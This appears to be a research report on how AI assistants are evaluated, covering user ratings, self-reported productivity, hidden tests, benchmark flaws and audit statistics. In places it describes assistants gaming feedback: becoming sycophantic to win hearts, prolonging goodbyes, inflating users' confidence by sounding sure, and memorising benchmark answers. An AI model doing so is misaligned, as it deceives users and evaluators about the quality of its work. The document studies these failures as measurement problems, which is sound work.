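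Some developers now use user ratings more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that predictions of thumbs-ups generally agreed with the team's main preference model on which versions of the chatbot were better, but an experiment with optimising such signals directly failed. The team now uses them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers. This still optimises for the signal, but less strongly. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies agreement with the user much as reinforcement learning does, and that the effect grows with the number of answers.

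### Exposure to each form of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart can be severe because users rate so few messages. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, a test with a million messages yields about 1,000 hearts, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 3 per cent. The 28 per cent rise at Meta was far larger. A test with 10,000 messages would yield about ten hearts, and chance would typically move that number by around 30 per cent, so a developer who picked the highest-rated of several versions would mostly be selecting for luck.

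The evidence for extremal Goodhart is more mixed. In the formula for agreement, a few sycophantic answers with exceptionally high scores can reverse the effect of training as the pressure increases, even if answers that correct the user score higher on average. This may be rare in practice. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet a stronger reward for hearts made the assistant less helpful. They suggest that training for hearts left less room to train for helpfulness, which is a simpler explanation than the relationship failing under pressure.

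Causal Goodhart has the best support. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Endorsement raised the ratings even when outside readers had judged the person to be wrong.

Williams and colleagues demonstrate the adversarial form most clearly, though with simulated users. The repeated goodbyes at Meta are a milder case with real users. Users can also be the adversaries, since some may reward harmful answers because they want more of them. Han and colleagues knowingly left such ratings in their training data.

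## Confidence and self-reported benefit

Evaluators also ask users how sure they are of the result, how much time the AI saved, and whether they would rely on it again. The replies concern different things, so they are not all evidence that the AI is helping. Confidence that an answer is right applies to one piece of work, and evaluators can check it against an answer key. Belief that the AI helped is a comparison with what would have happened without it, so checking that belief requires a control group. Trust in the AI is an expectation about its future work.

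In the encrypted-connection task, for example, a developer could mistakenly believe the code was secure and still be right that Copilot had saved time. Whether to trust Copilot with the next security task is a separate question.

Users' answers to different questions about a tool's benefit often diverge. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of engineers in which 86 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, though around 60 per cent said it saved them less than an hour a week. The two answers correlated at only 0.34. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the time workers said they saved was almost uncorrelated (0.008) with the change they reported in their output.

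### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often they are right, so that nine in ten of the answers they call 90 per cent certain are correct. If a user gives ten answers, states 90 per cent confidence in each, and gets six right, their confidence exceeds their 60 per cent accuracy by 30 percentage points.

Discrimination means having more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The user in the example has no discrimination, because all ten ratings are the same. If they had said 60 per cent each time, they would have been perfectly calibrated, but their ratings would not have helped them find the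 four wrong answers. If they had said 100 per cent for the six right answers and 80 per cent for the four wrong ones, they would have discriminated perfectly, but their average confidence would have been 32 points higher than their accuracy.

An assistant can raise accuracy and widen the gap at once. Suppose the same user, working alone, gets four answers right with 60 per cent confidence, a gap of 20 points. With the AI, accuracy rises by 20 points and confidence by 30. In general,

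rise in confidence = rise in accuracy + rise in the gap

An evaluator who used confidence as the score would credit the AI with 30 points of improvement when it had produced 20. If the gap between confidence and performance had stayed the same, it would have cancelled out. Whether the AI changes users' overconfidence therefore matters more for a team evaluation than whether users are overconfident.

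### Self-assessment after AI-assisted reasoning

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. In the first study, 246 participants worked with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, beside the questions and had to send it at least one prompt for each. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had got right. The comparison group was an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI and scored 9.5 on average. For the second study, the researchers recruited a new comparison group and promised a small bonus for accurate self-estimates.

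| Group | Actual score (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the first study, the AI users' bias was about twice that of the earlier sample, by a statistical model's estimate. The second study is the fairer comparison because both groups worked under the same conditions, and in it the people without AI overestimated their scores just as much as those with it. These large errors cancelled out, so the difference between the groups' self-estimates (3.5 points) almost matched the true uplift from ChatGPT (3.6 points).

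Asking people to imagine working without AI worked less well. Participants in the first study thought they would have solved 11.6 questions without AI, implying that ChatGPT added 4.9 points. Compared with the earlier sample, it added 3.5. This comparison is rough because the samples came from different studies, but it is a reason to ask both groups how they did instead of asking the AI users how much they gained.

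Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right, with or without AI. In the second study, the AUC was 0.62 for people who used ChatGPT and 0.61 for those who did not. On a 100-point scale, the ChatGPT users' confidence averaged 86 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong, so it would have been little help in choosing which answers to check. Participants who gave themselves higher ratings for technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

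Other experiments have found different effects of AI on the gap. In an early and influential study, Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on developers' self-assessments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with access to language models were more accurate, more confident and better calibrated than the control group, but both groups were still very overconfident. When participants said they were 100 per cent sure, they scored about 45 per cent with AI and 35 per cent without it.

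*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant differences in calibration or discrimination between five groups totalling 704 people, including one group without AI. On average, people in every group slightly underestimated their scores on a final test. In a statistics course described in *Beyond Access* (2026), 33 per cent of students without a language model were overconfident, compared with 19 per cent of those with unrestricted access and 21 per cent of those with a guided version. That study compared students' self-assessments with what they could do unaided, so it concerns their own ability, not the quality of work done with AI.

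An evaluator can't assume that a bias measured in one setting will cancel out in another. They have to measure the gap with the assistant under test, on similar tasks, in both conditions.

### Forecast, felt and measured speed

The best-known test of self-reported benefit comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed real bug reports and feature requests, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

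The researchers calculated the change in time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

with an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. Since developers had defined each task before the draw, they could not make the AI look faster by splitting one job into several. They forecast the time for each task with and without AI, and at the end of the study they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

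| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers estimated that AI had reduced the time they spent by a fifth, but it had increased it by almost a fifth. The measured increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Even at the low end, the developers' estimate would be off by 22 percentage points.

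These developers generally judged time fairly well. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times the tasks took. The measured slowdown is based on times they recorded themselves, but on the tasks with usable screen recordings, those times gave a slowdown of 24 per cent and the recordings gave 25 per cent. The developers knew how long a task had taken but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. A self-report of benefit depends on that second judgement, and so did the perceived productivity that GitHub used to validate acceptance rate.

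The slowdown itself may be specific to the setting. These projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well and often had context the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Even so, experienced professionals can spend many hours with a tool and still be wrong about whether it makes them faster.

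### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero (−38 to +9 per cent and −15 to +9 per cent, respectively). METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

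Developers' belief in the AI affected what METR could measure. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. Another did none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

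METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speedup. That conclusion assumes developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some support for this, because developers said AI was more useful on unfamiliar work, and the slowdown was smaller there. People may be able to rank tasks by how much AI helps even if they misjudge the average benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20 per cent after making a deliberately generous allowance for the missing developers and tasks, but does not present this as a best guess.

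Recorded times, the one kind of self-report that had proved reliable in the first trial, also became less reliable as the tools improved. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else while waiting has no obvious way to divide the minutes between the two tasks.

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. A dashboard built in a fraction of the usual time adds little value if the researcher would never have bothered to build it by hand. Answers to the different questions about value were moderately consistent, which makes careless answering less likely, but respondents could still be sincerely mistaken. METR's own staff reported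 the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between self-reported and vendor-reported gains, at the top of the published range, and independently measured ones, at the bottom. It argues that, because the models were comparable, the method of measurement alone explains why METR's first trial and a self-report study at Anthropic had different results. That claim is too strong, since the studies also involved different people working on different code.

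### When users judged the benefit well

Users do not always overstate what AI does for them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one in which freelance developers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56 per cent faster, but on average they estimated a gain of about 35 per cent. The review treats this as an underestimate, but the confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 21 to 89 per cent, so the developers may have been about right. The job was short and self-contained, and they could see the tests their code had to pass, so they could probably imagine doing it by hand much more easily than fixing a bug in a million lines of code.

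In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3 per cent of surveyed developers said that AI tools had increased their productivity. In editor logs, AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, while non-users typed only 75 more. The logs give the survey answers some support, but typing more does not necessarily mean producing more of value.

### Fluency, ease and missing effort

In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues found that users' subjective ratings of tools that explain an AI's decisions did not predict how well people made the decisions the tools were meant to support. A fluent explanation may make people feel that they understand without helping them see when the AI is wrong, which a good explanation should do.

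Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants didn't know enough to judge the answers themselves. In one experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether the AI sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some were only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

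Each question appeared about equally often with every style of explanation, so answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be correct. Participants were still more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

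Steyvers and colleagues measured each model's internal confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer. This probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations, so the explanations left out useful information about confidence. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the internal confidence, so that the AI sounded unsure when its internal confidence was low, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. An assistant's wording can therefore make users' confidence more accurate.

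A second explanation for inflated self-reports is that people mistake ease for speed. Screen recordings from METR's first trial show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. If this mix of activities is less tiring, the same hour may feel shorter. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (Akhoroz and Yildirim, 2025) suggests a similar reason why Copilot users in an earlier study felt much more productive despite a small measured gain.

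The evidence that people report saving time mainly because agents make work feel easier is mixed. In a company survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51 per cent of technical staff who used agents said the agents had reduced their mental load, and 31 per cent said the agents had increased it. These ratings correlated at only 0.11 with the hours that people said they saved. If ease were the main source of reported time savings, the correlation should be stronger. Even sincere reports can be incomplete, because the survey's question about hours covered only the respondent's own tool and left out time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material.

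AI may also remove the cues that normally prompt people to check their work. Someone who struggles with a problem learns that it is hard and that their answer might be wrong. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers weaken these cues, especially for novices, and encourage people to accept an answer without verifying it. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, about 59 per cent of participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. But in the second study, people who had worked through the questions unaided were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so effort was not a very informative cue on that test and losing it did little harm.

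### Why confidence matters anyway

A defender of these scores can reply that confidence matters in itself because people act on it. Developers ship a program when they are sure of it, and otherwise test it again or ask a colleague. An assistant doesn't help its users much if its work is good but they are too nervous to use it.

Confidence is worth measuring, but whether more of it is better depends on how often the answers are right. Suppose checking an answer takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour. A user who is 90 per cent confident skips the check because they expect to lose only 6 minutes on average by doing so. If only 60 per cent of the answers are right, they actually lose 24 minutes on average. A user with calibrated confidence would have spent 10 minutes checking instead, so raising confidence from 60 to 90 per cent wastes 14 minutes per answer. If nearly all the answers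 were right, the same rise would save time.

Becker and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their trial. Developers could use AI as little as they liked, but those it slowed down may have kept using it because they believed it was helping.

Better calibration does not guarantee better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the model's wording to its internal confidence, participants could better tell which answers were doubtful, but they did not choose more correct answers themselves. They had little knowledge of their own to draw on. At work, a user who doubts an answer can look it up or ask an expert, so knowing when to doubt should be more useful there.

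Easier work is a benefit in itself, and users are the best judges of it. After METR's first trial, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it other than speed. An evaluator who wants to know whether work has become less tiring should ask users directly and report their answers separately from hours saved.

### What happens when confidence becomes a target

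A company that picks the tool or team with the largest self-reported gain will probably overestimate that gain because of regressional Goodhart. In METR's survey, for example, seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

The case for extremal Goodhart is less direct. People tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, because their confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in language models, which were 88 per cent confident and 79 per cent accurate on average. A company that checked users' confidence against the facts only on routine tasks could not assume that the same relationship held on the hardest ones. But none of these studies selected assistants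 by their users' confidence, so they do not show how far such selection would push a product towards cases where confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

Causal Goodhart has strong experimental support. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the length and wording of explanations, people's confidence in the answers changed, but the accuracy of the answers did not.

If training produced the same changes, the case would be adversarial. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* warns that if users prefer assured answers, training on their feedback may teach a model to express more confidence. Rewarding users' stated confidence directly would strengthen that incentive. Suppose users are 95 per cent sure of an assistant's right answers and 50 per cent sure of its wrong ones. Better presentation can add at most 5 points to their confidence in a right answer, but up to 50 points to their confidence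 in a wrong one. The assistant would gain most by removing justified doubts. It would also learn to sound sure every time, so its wording would no longer help users decide what to check.

A developer could reward calibration instead, for example by penalising the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In the earlier example with six right answers out of ten, a user who states 90 per cent confidence throughout gets an average penalty of 0.33, and one who states 60 per cent gets 0.24. Inflating the user's confidence would therefore worsen the score. But to calculate the penalty, the developer must find out which answers were right from a source other than the user.

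## Independent ground truth and audits

A standard of correctness is independent when it relies on neither the user's verdict nor help from the AI under test. The answer key that Fernandes and colleagues used to mark their logic questions met both conditions because it came with the law-school exam. Tests that a programmer asks the assistant to write for its own code fail the second condition. An assistant that left out the check on the server's name would probably leave out a test for it too.

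Independence is a matter of where the standard comes from, so an independent standard can still be wrong.

### Tests, experts and later events

Hidden tests are the usual independent standard for code. Somebody writes the checks before the session, and a program runs them on the team's code. Hiding them prevents the person or the AI from writing code that passes those checks but fails on other inputs.

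When no program can check an answer, experts can decide the correct answer beforehand, taking as much time as they need. In medicine, when no single test reliably shows whether a patient has a disease, researchers may ask a panel of clinicians to decide from several tests. *Dichotomization of the reference standard* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) examined this practice. A panel used to evaluate a doctor who works with an AI would have to decide each case without seeing the AI's reading.

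An evaluator can also wait for events to show who was right. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a review of studies that tested whether MRI scans can detect early multiple sclerosis. The studies followed patients to see who developed the disease, with average follow-up ranging from 7 months to 14 years. Studies with shorter follow-up overestimated the share of true cases that MRI detects and underestimated the share of healthy people it clears. When symptoms appear only after a study ends, the study counts a scan that missed the disease as correct and a scan that detected it as a false alarm.

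Software has the same problem, since a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. Waiting is also awkward when a company like Cursor can replace its model every five hours. Some later events, such as whether accepted code is kept, still depend on the user's opinion.

### CentaurEval

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is a coding benchmark that uses hidden tests in the kind of team evaluation Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed. The researchers recruited 45 computer-science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, with up to an hour per task.

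In one task, participants get a list of customer transactions and have to write a function that examines every stretch of a given length, finds the most frequent values in it, and adds up all their occurrences. The scoring program compares the output with that of a simple, slow solution. The two must match exactly, and the participant's code must run much faster.

Participants could run some visible tests as they worked, but only the hidden ones counted. A solution succeeded if it passed every check of correctness, running time and memory use. Luo and colleagues also recorded the proportion of checks each solution passed. They tested Copilot alone on 450 versions of the tasks, then again with a researcher who fixed procedural failures but gave no help with the problem. The figures for the AI alone are for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the five models they tried.

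| Condition | Solutions that passed every check | 95% confidence interval | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18.9% | 12.1–28.2% | 33.5% |
| AI alone | 0.7% | 0.2–1.9% | 19.2% |
| AI with procedural help | 2.9% | 1.7–4.9% | 30.1% |
| Person and AI together | 31.1% | 22.5–41.3% | 50.3% |

Human-AI teams scored 12 points higher than the person alone and 30 points higher than the AI alone. The 30-point gain is weak evidence of the human's value, because Luo and colleagues chose tasks that AI would fail. They kept a task template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions and two other models each solved at most one of 10. They also wrote long, indirect task descriptions that would be hard for a model to interpret.

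The comparison with the person alone is more informative, though the design favours the team there too, because the tasks include repetitive work that is slow to do by hand within an hour. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that need a person today may not once models improve. They chose their models from those that Copilot's agent mode supported in July 2025.

After the tasks, participants rated their confidence in their solutions on a five-point scale, averaging 1.6 points higher for the work they had done with AI. They rated their trust in the AI's code at 4.1 out of 5 and in its explanations at 4.2. Yet 69 per cent of the joint solutions failed at least one hidden check, so an evaluator with only these ratings would have overrated the AI. The confidence ratings are hard to interpret, however, because participants gave one per condition, not one per task. They had also apparently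 seen their scores by then, since the same questionnaire asked whether the scores were accurate.

Because the hidden tests determine the score, Copilot cannot raise it by persuading a participant that unfinished code is ready. The participant would submit the code and the score would go down, whereas the same persuasion would have raised a user rating.

Luo and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4.1, to turn the templates into individual tasks, which could have compromised the second condition for independence. GPT-4.1 supplied settings such as company and function names, while people wrote the core problems and the method of checking them. Two experts also reviewed the results, so GPT-4.1 could have little influence on what counted as correct.

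### When the tests are wrong

Hidden tests can reject good work. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it cannot see. The benchmark involves no human teammate, but a team evaluation would use the same kind of tests.

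OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them.

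In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a working solution that gave the function a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. For example, one task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

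OpenAI found flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks it audited, but it audited tasks that models often failed, so this rate does not apply to the whole set. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 per cent of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers, since the projects are public and their code and release notes can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's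 release notes. Tests are effectively no longer hidden once a model has learned what they require. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests were too strict, as before. Others were too weak and passed incomplete solutions, which was the most common fault human reviewers found in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark.

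The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, sound tasks could account for at most 70 points of the top score, so at least 10 points must have come from broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or memory.

### Code that passes but that nobody would merge

A solution can pass a sound test and still be unusable, because tests cover only part of what a project needs. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written solutions as if deciding whether to add them to the project. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the solutions, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

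The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Sometimes the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and in more serious cases it broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise.

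Maintainers are not a perfect standard either. METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent approval gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, maintainers' approval was 35 points below the test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

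Dividing by 0.68 assumes a false-approval rate of zero in the approval formula. If maintainers approved one bad solution in ten, 34 per cent approval would imply that (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41 per cent, of solutions were good, rather than 50 per cent. METR's adjusted figures may therefore still overstate the models' performance somewhat.

METR found little sign that the tests rejected good work. Maintainers looked at 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks and found valid work among them for only one task. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because they measured different things. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing and counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR counted correct solutions that the tests did reject, in a small sample from three projects.

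### Answer keys made with AI suggestions

Many tasks have no tests, so researchers pay people to label examples and use the labels as an answer key. Labelling is slow, but if researchers speed it up by having an AI suggest labels for people to correct, the key depends on the AI.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this matters. They used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label went into the answer key if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or by Meta's Llama 3.1. The full experiment, which included a second set of conversations, had 410 participants.

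They then marked GPT-4's labels against each key using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds a label that the key lacks or misses one that the key contains. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided key and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. The label for people who based their decision on data appeared 4 times in the unaided key and 19 times in the key made with GPT-4. It went from the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination to tied for second most common.

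People who saw suggestions did not work faster, but in the New York experiments they felt more confident in their answers. They also agreed with one another more. In the unaided group, only 8 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed were chosen by all five people, compared with 38 per cent when the screen highlighted its proposals in advance. Researchers usually treat agreement between labellers as a sign of reliable labels, so the contaminated key would have looked better on this check.

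GPT-4's higher score is not evidence that the aided labels were better, because the score would have risen just as much if people had adopted its mistakes. Some of the aided labels may still have been better, since a suggestion can help a tired reader notice something they missed. The labels are a matter of interpretation, and even the unaided participants often disagreed.

A model's suggestions seem to influence experts too. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9 to 71.5 per cent when they could see its suggestions.

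Using a different AI to help with the labels may not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues marked Llama against GPT-4's labels, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the unaided human key. The two models evidently agree on some labels where people choose differently, so a key made with help from one would probably inflate the other's score.

Medical researchers call this fault incorporation bias, which occurs when a test's result forms part of the standard used to judge the test. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faults in shunts, tubes that drain excess fluid from around the brain. A shunt counted as faulty if the surgeons decided to operate. But the surgeons had looked at the X-rays and scans before deciding, so these tests were bound to look accurate.

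*The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes an extreme version of this problem. It reviews three studies of how well police officers recognise drug impairment, all of which used the same roadside sobriety test as both the method being tested and the standard for impairment.

A related fault, diagnostic review bias, occurs when the person who applies the standard already knows the test result. A radiologist who has heard that an ultrasound found a clot may search the next scan more carefully for one. Labellers who read an AI's suggestion before forming their own view are in much the same position.

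Statistics cannot repair labels that were influenced by the AI's suggestions. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of a traditional Chinese method, found that the diagnosis used as the reference standard often included, or may have included, the appearance of the tongue. It concludes that no adjustment "can restore the missing independence". An evaluator who suspects this problem can have people relabel a random sample of the data without suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues' unaided group did.

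A company can contaminate an answer key even without hiring labellers. If it uses the answers its users accepted as the correct answers in its next test, the key will include any mistakes those users missed. The code without the name check, for example, would become the model solution.

### Auditing what users approved

Live products rarely come with an answer key, but a company can check a random sample of the outputs its users have already judged. Suppose it draws 400 approved outputs at random and experts find that 60 are wrong, or 15 per cent. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

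1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.035

so the true share is probably within 3.5 points of 15 per cent. The size of the sample determines this margin almost entirely, and 400 outputs are about as informative about a million approvals as about 50,000.

The company then updates the assistant, and approval rises from 70 to 78 per cent of outputs. A new sample of 400 approved outputs contains 100 wrong ones, or 25 per cent. The rise is 10 points, with a margin of

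1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.055

or 5.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Before the update, 59.5 per cent of all outputs were both right and approved (0.70 × 0.85). Afterwards, the figure was 58.5 per cent (0.78 × 0.75). Wrong outputs account for the whole increase in approval.

Smaller changes need larger samples. To detect a rise from 15 to 18 per cent, the company would need roughly 1,200 outputs in each audit.

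### Auditing what users rejected

The audit shows that approval has become a worse guide to correctness. It doesn't show whether the assistant has become worse, because that also depends on the outputs users rejected. Suppose 60 per cent of the rejected outputs were wrong before the update. The table shows two possible outcomes after it, both of which fit the audit of approved outputs exactly.

| | Before the update | After, if most rejections are justified | After, if most are not |
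|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Approved outputs that are wrong | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Rejected outputs that are wrong | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| All outputs that are right | 71.5% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Wrong outputs that users approve | 37% | 54% | 75% |

In the middle case, the assistant makes more mistakes and users catch a smaller share of them. In the last case, the assistant has improved slightly, but its users can hardly tell correct outputs from incorrect ones any more. A company would respond differently to these two situations, but it can tell them apart only by auditing rejected outputs.

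In medicine, checking only the positive results causes partial verification bias. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, this makes a test look better at finding true cases and worse at clearing healthy people. In the extreme case for user approval, the company checks only approved outputs. Its sample then contains no rejected outputs, so users appear to approve every output, right or wrong.

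Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows that checking only the cases a model flags can be misleading. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. It wrongly labelled fewer than 1 per cent of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a check of the jobs it had flagged would have found very few errors. But it missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8 per cent more than similar ones it caught. A researcher who relied on the labels would have underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40 per cent.

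Labelling more advertisements would not have helped, because the model would have kept missing the same kind of job. In 200 simulated repetitions of the analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval never included the true value. Farahat recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged records and hiding the outcome from the people who check them. In a team audit, the outcome to hide from the auditor is the user's rating.

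### Correcting a large number of ratings

An audit can also make the unaudited ratings more useful. The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combines many cheap, unreliable measurements with a few trustworthy ones. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt it to compare machine-translation systems, with automatic scores as the cheap measurement and human judgement as the trustworthy one. Here, user ratings would be the cheap measurement and the audit would supply the trustworthy one:

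corrected average = λ × (average rating of unaudited outputs) + average over audited outputs of (true score − λ × rating)

The number λ determines how much weight the ratings get. At zero, the formula ignores them and returns the result of the audit.

Take the middle column of the table and suppose that users have rated 100,000 outputs and approved 78 per cent. The company draws 400 at random from all of them. Auditors find that 256 are right, or 64 per cent, and the users had approved 316, or 79 per cent. The best λ in this case is about 0.5, which gives

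0.5 × 78 + (64 − 0.5 × 79) = 63.5 per cent

Users approved slightly more of the audited outputs than of the rest, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average. The formula therefore lowers the audit's estimate by half a point. It lowers the raw approval rate by 14.5 points.

For any fixed λ, the corrected average is unbiased even when the ratings are badly biased, provided the company chose the audited outputs at random. Gao and colleagues show that the share of audit work saved by using the ratings is roughly the square of the correlation between ratings and correctness. In this example the correlation is 0.43, so the ratings save about 19 per cent of the audit work. Adding them to the audit reduces the margin of error from 4.7 points to 4.2.

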